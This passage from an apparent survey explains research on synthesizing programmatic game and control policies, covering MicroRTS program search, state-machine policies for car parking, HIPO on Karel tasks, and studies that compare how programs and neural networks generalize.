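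The MicroRTS methods usually output a single program, which would be a problem if the game were like rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another. Moraes and colleagues therefore assume that some program in the language does at least as well as any other against every opponent. Three players in the 2021 tournament beat one another in a cycle, but the assumption could still hold because a fourth player might beat all three.

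Fictitious play also takes more computation than iterated best response. After 50 rounds, each candidate has to play up to 50 opponents instead of one. But a single opponent gives the search little information. If a program loses badly, nearly all of its neighbors lose too, so the results don't show which of them is an improvement.

### Giving the search more to go on

Mariño and colleagues made the language smaller for each map, then used iterated best response. Their software runs a match between a tree-search player and itself, then selects a small set of commands that can reproduce the player's actions. It also removes any test that was always true or always false during the match.

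The search starts from a random script. In each of 400 rounds, it makes 70 edited copies of the current script and 20 new random scripts. Each of these 90 scripts plays against the current script twice, once from each side. The best one replaces the current script if it wins both matches, or wins one and draws the other. A full run therefore takes 72,000 matches.

Four professional programmers wrote scripts in the same language. Averaged over four maps and all opponents, the win rates were:

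| Source of the scripts | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Best programmer | 79.8% |
| Search with the smaller language | 68.6% |
| Other three programmers | 63.6%, 51.4%, 50.8% |
| Search with the full language | 54.7% |

Making the language smaller raised the search's win rate by about 14 percentage points. The search had the highest win rate on the 8×8 and 24×24 maps, but only 39.4% on a 9×8 map, where the best programmer had 99.4%. Both scripts attacked with ranged units on that map, but the search's script spent almost all its resources on barracks and trained so many workers that they got in each other's way. The language clearly allowed a much better strategy than the search found.

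Medeiros and colleagues looked for a way to tell losing programs apart. They recorded two matches by another player and counted the units it trained and the resources it collected. When two programs do equally well in matches, their search prefers the one whose totals are closer to the recorded ones. For each type of unit, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{|n - n'|}{\max(n, n')}$$

where n and n′ are the numbers that the program and the recorded player trained. If the program trains 4 ranged units and the player trained 10, the similarity is 0.4. The program's score is the average over all unit types and resources.

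The recorded player doesn't have to be good. Two of the three players used never won a match against COAC. A program that matches even a weak player's totals at least collects resources and builds a barracks before training ranged units. The program then serves as a sketch, but a looser one than in the racing experiments, because the search can still change any part of it.

The search uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck. If a change lowers the win rate by Δ, the search accepts it with probability e^(−200Δ/T), where the temperature T falls from 100 to 1. For example, if the old program won both of its matches and the new one wins only one of two, Δ is 0.5. The chance of accepting the new program is then 37% at T = 100, but about 1 in 22,000 at T = 10.

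Each search ran for up to two days on one processor. Searches with sketches found programs that beat COAC on all four maps, which ranged from 16×16 to 64×64, while searches without sketches found none that beat it on the two largest. Comparing individual actions instead of totals worked less well, because a crucial action such as building a barracks may occur only once in a match. COAC was the only opponent during the search, so these results don't show how well the programs would do against other opponents.

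Even a player that moves at random can provide a useful sketch. In the dice game Can't Stop, where players must decide when to stop rolling, a random player won about 2.8% of its games against a strong handwritten strategy. Programs found only by imitating the random player won 24%, and programs found by using it as a sketch and then searching for wins won 52%.

*Show Me the Way!* (Aleixo and Lelis, 2023) removed the need for a recorded player. Its bilevel search looks for programs and useful targets at the same time. A target is seven numbers: how many workers, light units, heavy units and ranged units to train, how many bases and barracks to build, and how many resources to collect.

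Suppose the target includes six workers, one barracks and ten ranged units. Among programs with equal match results, the search chooses the one that comes closest to these numbers. The method then learns from the match results which targets tend to lead to wins, and uses this to choose later targets. It also saves the programs it tries, so each new search can start from the one closest to the new target.

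Aleixo and Lelis held a tournament with 24 players on maps of 24×24, 32×32 and 64×64. Two versions of the bilevel search had the highest win rates, 89% and 88%, ahead of COAC at 77% and Mayari at 74%. Simulated annealing without targets reached 65% and 64%. The bilevel programs had an advantage because their searches could reuse programs from another map. In separate tests without this reuse, the bilevel search still did better than plain annealing.

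Surprisingly, fictitious play and iterated best response did about equally well in this tournament. Aleixo and Lelis think this is because of how they chose the entrants. They took the last 20 programs from each search, had them play one another, and entered the best one. Choosing entrants this way tests each program against many opponents, which is the main benefit of fictitious play.

### Keeping only the useful opponents

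Moraes and colleagues designed their 2023 method, the Local Learner, to provide the information that fictitious play does with fewer matches. They explain it with a game in which poachers attack some of a park's gates and rangers choose which gates to defend. The rangers win only if they defend every gate the poachers attack.

Suppose one poacher program attacks gates 1, 2 and 3, and another attacks gates 1, 2 and 5. If the second beats every ranger program found so far, double oracle may use it as the only opponent. The next ranger program then needs to defend only gates 1, 2 and 5, so it can leave gate 3 open.

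The Local Learner would normally keep both poacher programs. It works as follows:

1. Search for a program that does well against the current set of opponents, and record the results of every candidate.
2. Have the best candidate play all earlier opponents, including any that the method has dropped. If a dropped opponent beats it, put that opponent back and search again.
3. List the candidates that lost to at least one current opponent. Find a small group of opponents that together beat every candidate on the list, and drop the rest.
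4. Add the new program to its own side's set, then search for a program for the other side.

In the example, a ranger program that defends gates 1, 2 and 3 loses only to the second poacher program, and one that defends gates 1, 2 and 5 loses only to the first. If the search tries both, neither poacher program can be dropped. Finding the smallest group in step 3 can take too long, so the method repeatedly picks the opponent that beats the most remaining candidates.

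The MicroRTS tournament used seven maps, from 8×8 to 32×32. For each way of choosing opponents, Moraes and colleagues ran the search eight times and entered the best of the eight programs. The Local Learner's programs had the highest overall win rate, 72%, compared with 67% for double oracle, 63% for fictitious play, 62% for Mayari, 46% for iterated best response and 43% for COAC. The lead over double oracle is uncertain, because the Local Learner won only 57% of their direct matches and the results varied widely.

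### Programs against neural agents

Neither of the 2023 tournaments included RAISocketAI. In 2025, Moraes and colleagues tested programs produced by InnateCoder against RAISocketAI. InnateCoder builds programs from pieces of code written by a language model. In MicroRTS, it takes these pieces from 120 programs written by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and it uses the Local Learner to choose opponents.

The complete programs written by the language models played poorly, but some of their parts were useful, such as a loop that trains workers up to a fixed number. The search did worse than ordinary hill climbing when it used pieces of random programs instead, so the language models' knowledge probably helped. On a 16×8 map, a library of 5,000 pieces worked better than one of 1,400, but 30,000 pieces brought no further improvement.

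The table compares InnateCoder's win rates against the three champions with those of the 2023 Local Learner. InnateCoder's figures are averages for nine randomly chosen programs on four maps, from 9×8 to 64×64.

| System | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Learner (2023) | 76% | 66% | Not tested |
| InnateCoder with GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% |
| InnateCoder with Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% |
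| InnateCoder with both models | 70% | 46% | 73% |

With pieces from both models, InnateCoder usually beat RAISocketAI but lost slightly more often than it won against Mayari. With GPT-4o alone, the pattern reversed. Some of this may be chance, since there were only nine programs. Moraes and colleagues point out that InnateCoder trains only against programs in its own language, while the champions can use strategies that this language can't express. Improving against those programs therefore doesn't guarantee better results against the champions.

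InnateCoder also won more than 70% of its matches against neural networks that learned by playing against themselves, using PPO. The best of the 15 networks tied with it, winning five matches and losing five. Both methods trained for 300 million game steps on a 16×16 map. Training a network took about three days on a machine with a graphics processor, while InnateCoder took less than 36 hours on one ordinary processor. The networks had the advantage of training for one fixed starting position.

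### How fair are these comparisons?

The synthesized programs could specialize, because each search used the map on which its program would later compete. Aleixo and Lelis even synthesized a separate program for each starting position. COAC and Mayari, by contrast, are general players that people wrote before these experiments. The comparison with RAISocketAI is more even in this respect, because its training also included fine-tuning for specific maps. All of these results come from the researchers' own tournaments, not official competitions.

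Program search had more computing time than its opponents in some experiments and less in others. In the 2021 study, the programmers took an average of 66 minutes to write all four scripts. The search ran ten times per map on a 56-core machine, and each run took about 30 minutes on the small maps and seven hours on the 24×24 map. But RAISocketAI had a larger training budget than InnateCoder.

The commands in the language also give the programs an advantage over the PPO networks, which had to learn to control units through basic actions. No network in these experiments had the same commands, so the results can't separate the benefit of searching for programs from the benefit of the commands.

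The same commands can also be a handicap when a battle depends on precise movement. Mariño and colleagues included an 18×8 map where each player starts with seven combat units and there are no workers or resources. A tree-search player that controls individual moves won most matches there against the synthesized script, which had a win rate of 25%. The best programmer's script had a win rate of 50% against the same player. Both scripts used the same language, so the search that produced the synthesized script was also partly responsible for its poor result.

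### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The older champions are still common test opponents. The MicroRTS LLM Competition, part of a 2026 conference, tests language models against six existing players, including COAC, on 8×8 and 16×16 maps. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains neural agents and uses RAISocketAI as one of its opponents. In 2025, the main MicroRTS AI Competition had an informal track for newer techniques that need more time or extra technology.

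Language models can also search for a best response. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) computes the best mix of the current programs, as double oracle does, and then has a language model write a program to beat that mix. InnateCoder used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so its results are a poor guide to how well this could work now.

More recent evidence comes from Planet Wars, another real-time strategy game. Contest organizers randomly vary settings such as the number of planets and how fast they grow, so an agent can't specialize in one map. GalacticArmada, an agent designed by a system that uses a language model to evolve code, placed third in planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*. In June, Lucas (2026) wrote in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* that such systems had not yet matched the best results, which came from human ingenuity and reinforcement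 learning. The winner of that year's contest at the AAMAS conference combined handwritten rules with simulations of each proposed action's outcome.

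## How can a program solve tasks longer than those it was trained on?

The MicroRTS programs run from the top at every decision and store nothing from the previous one. Such a program can repeat a behavior only if its current observations trigger it again. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) wanted policies that could be trained on short tasks to perform a repeating behavior, then continue it for as many repetitions as a longer task requires. They call this property inductive generalization.

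The main example is a car that has to leave a parking space without touching the cars in front and behind. This is easy in a wide gap, but in a tight one the car must go forward and back several times. Training on wider gaps doesn't include the longest sequences, although they consist of the same moves. The policy also needs some memory, because halfway between the other two cars the right action may be forward or backward, depending on which way the car was already going.

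### State machine policies

A state machine policy remembers one thing, its current mode. Inala and colleagues define it by five parts, ⟨M, H, G, m_s, m_e⟩:

- M is a finite set of modes.
- H holds one action function per mode, H_m, which maps an observation to an action.
- G holds a switching condition for each pair of modes, which maps an observation to a number.
- m_s and m_e are the start and end modes.

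In mode m, with observation o, the policy takes the action H_m(o). The next mode is

$$m_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{m'} G_m^{m'}(o) & \text{if that largest value is at least } 0 \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fixed order breaks ties, and the run ends when the policy reaches m_e. In the experiments, an action function is either a constant or proportional to one observation. A switching condition compares an observation with a threshold, or joins such comparisons with "and" or "or".

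The machine that the method found for parking has three modes besides the start and end:

| Mode | Speed | Steering | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | To "back and right" when the front gap is at most 0.31; to "straighten" when x is at most −1.13 |
| Back and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | To "forward and left" when the rear gap is at most 0.33 |
| Straighten | 1.6 | −0.35 | To the end when the car's angle is at most 1.58 |

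The car starts by driving forward and left. Its sideways position, x, decreases as it moves left. An angle of 1.58 radians is almost exactly a right angle, which here means the car is parallel to the lane.

Suppose the car starts at x = 0, and each round of driving forward and back moves it 0.4 meters to the left. The car gets clear in the third round. If a tighter gap allows only 0.1 meters per round, the car needs 12 rounds. The same machine handles both cases because it doesn't store a fixed number of rounds. Every round must make some progress, though, so the machine can still fail if the gap is too small.

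### Why plain imitation fails here

Methods such as NDPS imitate a teacher by matching its action in each recorded situation. In the parking task, the teacher may pass through the same place twice, driving forward at 2.4 the first time and backward at 2.0 the second. A learner without modes that averages the two would choose a speed of 0.2 and hardly move. A learner needs whole trajectories to learn when to change modes.

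An unconstrained teacher that plans separately for each starting position may leave one parking space in two long moves and another in five short ones, with different steering angles and turning points each time. All of these plans may earn the maximum reward, but no small state machine can reproduce them all.

### How adaptive teaching works

Inala and colleagues' solution, adaptive teaching, adjusts the teacher to the student in every round. The student is the state machine. The teacher is a set of loop-free plans, one for each sampled starting position. A plan is a list of actions with durations, such as "forward and left for 1.2 seconds, then back and right for 0.9 seconds". For starting position x_k, the teacher looks for the plan

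$$\tau_k = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \left[\lambda R(\tau) + \log p(\tau \mid \pi, x_k)\right]$$

R is 0 if the car reaches its goal safely and negative otherwise. The second term favors plans that the current machine π is likely to produce. The machine's parameters are random during training, with a mean and a spread, so that this probability is meaningful. The constant λ, set to 100, balances the two terms.

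One round has these steps:

1. Run the current machine several times from each starting position, and keep the ten runs with the best combination of reward and probability.
2. Improve a plan's reward by gradient-based optimization, with a penalty for moving away from those ten runs.
3. Estimate the probability that each segment of each plan belongs to each mode.
4. Set each mode's action to the weighted average of its segments.
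5. Find switching conditions that become true when the teacher changes actions, and not earlier.

Steps 3 and 4 alternate several times within a round, using a standard technique called expectation-maximization. Trying every grouping would be infeasible, since ten plans of ten segments each can be grouped into four modes in 4¹⁰⁰ ways. For example, if two segments steer at 0.30 and 0.40 and belong to "forward and left" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the new steering angle for that mode is the weighted average (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.40)/1.5 = 0.34.

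In step 5, a greedy search tries each observation with "at most" and "at least", fits a threshold numerically, and keeps the best test before considering another. If the teacher stopped driving forward at front gaps of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.33, a threshold near 0.31 fits well.

In one example with two starting positions, the teacher's plans earned the maximum reward of 0 in both of the first two rounds. The student's rewards were −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round, and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second. The student improved because the teacher switched to equally good plans that were easier to copy.

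PROPEL also keeps its teacher close to the program, but its teacher is the program plus a neural correction. Adaptive teaching needs a model of how the car moves because it uses that model to optimize the plans. If the model is unknown, Inala and colleagues suggest learning it from data.

Neural teachers can need similar constraints. Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026), in *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, study numbered series of tasks, such as moving the blocks of a tower one at a time. They train a separate network for some of the tasks, then fit one formula that turns each network's weights into the next one's. Networks trained independently can differ too much for a single formula to fit, so training penalizes each network for moving away from the one before it. On unseen tasks, the method did about six times as well as an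 earlier one that learned the formula directly from reward. But the unseen tasks lay between the first and last training tasks, so this doesn't test longer series.

### The original experiments

Inala and colleagues tested eight control tasks. The last column shows whether an ordinary neural network trained with PPO also did well under the test conditions.

| Task | Training | Test | Modes | Network generalized |
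|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking: distance between the other cars | 12–13.5 m | 11–12 m | 3 | No |
| Quadcopter: length of obstacle course | 40 m | 80 m | 2 | No |
| Quadcopter with unseen, evenly spaced obstacles | 60 m | 120 m | 2 | No |
| CartPole: duration and pole length | 5 s, 0.5 | 300 s, 1.0 | 2 | No |
| Pendulum: mass | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | 2 | Yes |
| Swimmer: length of body segments | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | Yes |
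| Acrobot: masses | 0.2–0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2 | Yes |
| MountainCar: engine power | 0.0005–0.0015 | 0.0003–0.0005 | 2 | Yes |

The main comparison counted how many of 1,000 runs reached the goal safely on the first six tasks. The state machines succeeded in every run on four of them. On the two quadcopter courses, some runs crashed, but only near the end of the course.

The networks' successes suggest that memory matters more than repetition. A heavy pendulum may need many swings, but the state machine found the rule of pushing in the direction the pendulum is already moving. That rule needs no memory, because the pendulum's motion supplies the repetition. In the parking task, the network did not do well, even in training, until Inala and colleagues added the previous step's observations to its input.

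Networks with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from step to step, often did poorly in training and generalized worse than the ordinary networks. Optimizing the state machine directly, without a teacher, also gave poor results in training, so the teacher was essential to finding these machines.

More training data didn't make the parking network generalize either. As the training range widened to include tighter gaps, its test performance rose at first, then fell because the network could no longer learn the training tasks well. The state machine generalized from a wide range of training gaps.

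These results come from the best of five training runs for each method, selected by training performance, so they provide little evidence of how reliably the method works. The method did much worse when *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* reran the parking task, as the next section describes. Some of the tests changed the physics instead of making the task longer.

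The method is designed for machines with few modes. Four modes allow 12 transitions, and 20 modes allow 380. Each transition may be present or absent, so the number of possible structures grows from 2¹², or 4,096, to 2³⁸⁰. Inala and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right structure could take an exponential amount of training data.

### Whole programs as modes

A machine with only a few modes can do more if each mode is a program with its own loops and conditions. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) describes this design, in which a transition function chooses the next program. *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls the programs options, the usual reinforcement learning term for skills that run for several steps before returning control.

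Their method, HIPO, finds three or five Karel programs by searching a LEAPS embedding space, one program at a time. Searching for the highest return each time could produce several versions of the same program, so HIPO multiplies a candidate's score by a diversity factor:

$$\text{diversity}(z) = \sigma\left(-\max_i \cos(z, z_i)\right)$$

Here z is the candidate's vector, the z_i are the vectors of the programs already chosen, and σ is the sigmoid function. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A candidate with a return of 0.60 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.60 × 0.29 = 0.17. One with a return of 0.40 and a cosine of 0 scores 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so HIPO ranks it higher.

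The programs must also work well together. A program that walks to the next room may earn no reward by itself but allow another to collect markers there. HIPO therefore runs each candidate in random sequences with the programs already chosen, and uses the average return of those sequences in place of the candidate's own return.

A neural network then learns the transitions with PPO. It receives the whole grid and the current program, and chooses the next program or ends the episode. HPRL also uses a neural network to choose programs but runs only five per episode, while HIPO can reuse its small set as many as 1,000 times.

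Lin and colleagues designed five Karel tasks that take more than 3,000 steps:

- In Seesaw, the robot collects markers that appear alternately in two rooms.
- In Up-N-Down, it does the same at the top and bottom of a staircase.
- In Farmer, it repeatedly fills a grid with markers and then collects them.
- In Inf-DoorKey, it picks up or places markers to open the way through four rooms.
- In Inf-Harvester, new markers keep appearing as it collects the old ones.

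The table gives average returns over five random seeds, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Seesaw | Up-N-Down | Farmer | Inf-DoorKey | Inf-Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPO | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| HIPO without compatibility test | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| HIPO without diversity factor | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| HIPO's programs in random order | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
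| Network choosing single actions as options | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary PPO network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Hill climbing on one program | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| HPRL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| LEAPS | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

HIPO had the highest score on four tasks. It needed both the programs and the network that orders them, since random ordering failed almost completely and single actions did worse on every task. On Inf-Harvester, where the robot needs only one kind of behavior, a single program found by hill climbing did better. When Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison of the program-based methods with 32 seeds, HIPO kept its lead on the other four, although its Farmer score fell to 0.51.

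The researchers also made three of the tasks up to 16 times longer without retraining. In Farmer, for instance, the training task ended after 10 rounds of filling and collecting, and the longest test had 160. On Farmer and Inf-DoorKey, HIPO's performance fell much less than the other methods' did. On Inf-Harvester it fell only slightly, but so did the ordinary PPO network's. The grids stayed the same size in these tests, so HIPO's network probably encountered mostly familiar situations and only had to keep making the same choices for longer.

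A person can read each program but not the rule for choosing the next one, because a neural network makes that choice. Lin and colleagues extract a state machine from the network afterward by sorting its observations into a limited number of codes. The machine for Farmer has 31 codes, and its diagram labels them only by number, so a reader can't tell what the robot saw when it switched programs. Fewer codes give a simpler machine but can lower performance.

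### Modes, loops and recurrent networks

A loop inside a program can do the same job as a cycle of modes. The parking policy could be written as:

```
repeat
    drive forward and left until clear or close to the front car
    if clear, leave the loop
    drive back and right until close to the rear car
straighten
```

Here the memory is the program's current line. Carvalho and colleagues describe earlier Karel policies as programs that pause at a line to act and then resume from there. InnateCoder, by Moraes and colleagues, also treats pieces of code as options, but it joins them into one larger program, so it needs no neural network to choose between them.

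A WHILE loop can generalize to longer tasks because it can continue until an observation changes, whereas "REPEAT 10 times" always stops after ten rounds. A machine whose mode variable has only three values can't use it to count to 100, so it relies on its observations to tell when the work is done.

In some tasks, a program needs to remember only its last action. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* points out that a decision tree could solve the parking task if its input included the last action. If that action was to drive forward, the tree would choose it again until the car got too close to the one in front.

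A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, stores its memory in a vector of numbers that it updates at every step. This vector can hold far more than a mode variable, but the network has to learn what to store. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with tasks that require tracking a hidden state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A recurrent network trained on the correct states tracked them perfectly in sequences four times as long as those in training. Networks trained only on reward often failed to learn the states. In one group of 103 tasks, where no input ever merges two states into one, the networks for 86 tasks failed Allchin's test for whether they had learned the state. These results suggest that recurrent networks can represent the states but have difficulty learning them from reward.

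The vector can also drift during a long run. According to *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), recurrent models fail on long sequences when their memory reaches values that never came up in training. With simple changes to training, models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens can handle 128,000. A mode variable can't drift this way because it has only a few possible values.

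Trained recurrent policies can nevertheless develop something like a cycle of modes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that the memory of such policies settled into stable loops in mazes and video games, and returned to them after a disturbance. But the agents repeated the same task over many episodes, and Li and colleagues attribute the loops partly to the regular resets between episodes.

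Limiting the size of a neural network's memory can also help. The network in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) regularly rewrites a fixed-size summary. It maintained its performance on tasks eight times longer than those in training, while networks with growing memories got worse. The training tasks had at most 500 steps. On one task with a key and a door, the network recovered from a layout change in only about a third of cases.

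When a task is longer because it involves more objects, a policy can still solve it if its rules use variables instead of naming each object. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes a method that learns rules from demonstrations and then replaces the specific objects in those rules with variables. A rule for moving one block can then apply to any block in a taller tower. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, these policies work for any number of objects, and therefore for tasks of any length.

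## Do programs generalize better than neural networks?

Researchers have long cited generalization as a main reason to write policies as programs. A policy generalizes if it still does well in out-of-distribution (OOD) situations, which differ systematically from those in its training. In 2020, the state machines for parking did this by getting out of tighter gaps than those in training. Most of the other evidence comes from the racing simulator TORCS and the Karel grid world. In 2025, a group that included a developer of several program search methods challenged much of that evidence.

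### Unfamiliar race tracks and faulty sensors

In 2018, Verma and colleagues tested their networks and NDPS programs on four tracks that neither had trained on but that were about as difficult as the training tracks. The programs finished all four races, and the networks finished none.

| Training track | New track | Network crashed after | Program's average lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
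| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The networks got about halfway around E-Road and Alpine-2, and almost completed their first lap of Ruudskogen.

The programs also steered more smoothly, judging by the standard deviation of the steering commands in a race. On CG-Speedway-1, it was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network, and on Aalborg it was 0.25 and 0.90. Steering commands in TORCS run from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.90 means that the network steered at more than half of the maximum angle at least about three quarters of the time.

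But this measure ignores the order of the commands, so a car that constantly twitches slightly from side to side can score better than one that takes two long bends cleanly. Verma and colleagues also proved a property of one steering program that is closer to the everyday meaning of smoothness. If the car's sideways movements over six steps add up to less than 0.006, or three centimeters on a track 10 meters wide, the steering changes by less than 0.11 from one step to the next.

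In another test, the sensors for engine speed and track position randomly returned an empty reading instead of the true value. Verma and colleagues chose these two sensors because the programs depend on them. The table shows how far each policy drove before crashing.

| Track | Chance of blocking | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
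| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

This choice of sensors should have favored the network, which still had 27 others. But the networks had trained with working sensors, so the test doesn't show how well a network would perform if it had trained with faulty ones.

The 2019 PROPEL experiments were larger. Verma and colleagues trained policies on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, which gives 20 pairs. The table counts the pairs where at least half of the 25 training runs produced a policy that could finish a lap.

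| Policy | All 20 pairs | The 12 pairs with training on G-Track, E-Road or Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| PROPEL program | 10 | 5 |
| PROPEL tree | 5 | 3 |
| DDPG network | 2 | 2 |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison. Most networks crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 even after training there, so their crashes elsewhere are weak evidence about transfer. On the 12 remaining pairs, the trees did hardly better than the networks. When a network did transfer, it was faster than the program. Networks trained on Aalborg lapped G-Track in 91 seconds, compared with 201 for programs.

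The programs also had the advantage of PROPEL's handwritten starting controller, which never crashed. If Verma and colleagues used the same controller everywhere, as their description suggests, it could already finish all 20 pairs. After training on a single track, the programs were faster but could no longer finish half of those pairs. The trees were faster still on every training track but could no longer finish three quarters of the pairs.

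### Karel programs on larger grids

In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues took LEAPS programs for 8×8 or 12×12 grids and ran them on 100×100 grids. Each table entry shows the return on the small grid, then on the large one.

| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | FourCorner | TopOff | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
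| LSTM network with the same local view | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| VIPER tree | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.69 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.51 → 0.04 |
| Network that sees the whole grid | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.90 → 0.00 |

A network that takes the whole grid as input can't accept a larger one, so for the last row Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the large grid. The zeros in that row mean that the network couldn't learn on the large grid, and they don't measure transfer from the smaller one.

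LEAPS kept its full score on two tasks and lost most or all of it on two others. The losses came from programs that suited only a small grid. The TopOff program repeats its routine three times because the row on a small grid has three markers on average. The Harvester program is a list of actions with no loops.

People can make the same mistake. In FourCorner, the robot must put a marker in each corner. One participant in the editing experiment described earlier repaired a LEAPS program with the line "REPEAT 9 times: move". The repaired program earned a perfect score on the 12×12 grid, but on a larger one the robot would stop far from the corner. "WHILE frontIsClear: move" would work on both.

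Trivedi and colleagues also tested new layouts on grids of the original size. When training covered only 5% of the possible TopOff layouts, LEAPS's score fell by 16%, to 0.67. The score of the network that takes the whole grid as input fell by 59%, to 0.13. On Harvester, where this network had done best, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.04.

### The 2025 reruns

In June 2025, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* reported new experiments on racing, Karel and parking. The challenge came from within the field, since one of the paper's four authors, Levi Lelis, also worked on the hill-climbing study of Karel and on many of the MicroRTS methods.

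For racing, the study tested whether the programs transferred because they drove more slowly. It trained new DDPG networks with the reward

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|p|$$

The original reward has β = 1, and the new one has β = 0.5. All three terms are proportional to the speed V, so the reward equals V times (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |p|). Driving faster raises the reward when this factor is positive and lowers it when the factor is negative. Suppose p is 0 at the center line and 1 at the edge of the track. If the car points straight along the track, the factor turns negative at the edge when β = 1 and halfway to the edge when β = 0.5. If the car is on the center line, the factor turns negative at an angle of 45 degrees when β = 1 and about 27 degrees when β = 0.5.

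Many of these cautious networks could finish tracks they had never seen:

| Training track | Networks trained | Learned the training track | Finished the new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 30 | 13 | 10 on CG Track 2, 9 on E-Road |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 | 4 on Alpine-2, 4 on Ruudskogen |

The study reports success rates of 76% on CG Track 2 and 69% on E-Road, counting only the 13 networks that had learned to drive. Out of all 30 networks, the rates are 33% and 30%. For Aalborg, the rate is 100% of the networks that learned, or 27% of all 15.

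The lower figures matter to anyone who wants a working policy from a single training run. But comparing them with NDPS isn't fair, because every NDPS program also needs a network that has learned to drive, and the 2018 paper doesn't report failed training runs. If we count only policies that learned their training track, the 2018 programs succeeded three times out of three. A method with a true success rate of 37% would do that about one time in 20, so three successes are too few to show that programs transfer more reliably than cautious networks.

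The reruns don't isolate the effect of the reward either, because the results for β = 1 come from the 2018 paper and the new networks may differ from the old ones in other ways. For example, training for the new networks included a small penalty on the size of the weights, which can make a network rely on fewer inputs. The study also didn't repeat the 2018 tests of smoothness or faulty sensors.

### A small network on a large grid

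The Karel rerun is the strongest part of the challenge. Its network had one small hidden layer and no recurrent memory. Its inputs were four facts about the robot's immediate surroundings, such as whether there is a wall in front, and the robot's last action. The last action matters because a robot on a staircase can have the same view going up and going down.

This network scored 1.00 on StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorner, on both the small and the large grids. These scores are averages over 30 training runs, each tested from 10 starting positions. LEAPS matched it on StairClimber and Maze but did much worse on TopOff and FourCorner.

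Four yes-or-no facts and five possible last actions give the network only 80 possible inputs, apart from the first step. The network therefore does the same job as a table with 80 rows. A larger grid adds no new rows, so the robot only has to follow the same rules for longer. In a maze, for instance, it can follow the wall on its right however large the maze is. The network's inputs are therefore barely out-of-distribution, even though the whole grid is.

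A limited view alone is not enough for a network to generalize. The LSTM network in the 2021 experiments had the same local view, but it failed on large mazes and rarely learned even the small StairClimber task. The rerun also needed careful tuning. It searched up to 216 combinations of settings and chose the best by performance in training. The study mentions only four other settings that transferred fully on four tasks.

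On Harvester, the network's score fell from 0.59 to 0.04. Episodes ended after 10,000 steps, and the robot needs about two actions per cell, one to pick up the marker and one to move on, so any policy could clear at most about half of a 100×100 grid. The network still scored far below that limit.

### Parking again

The study used the 2020 method to train 30 state machines and also trained 15 deep Q-networks. It then tested each policy on 100 starting positions with gaps like those in training and 100 with tighter gaps.

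| Result | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training cases | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 tighter cases | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |

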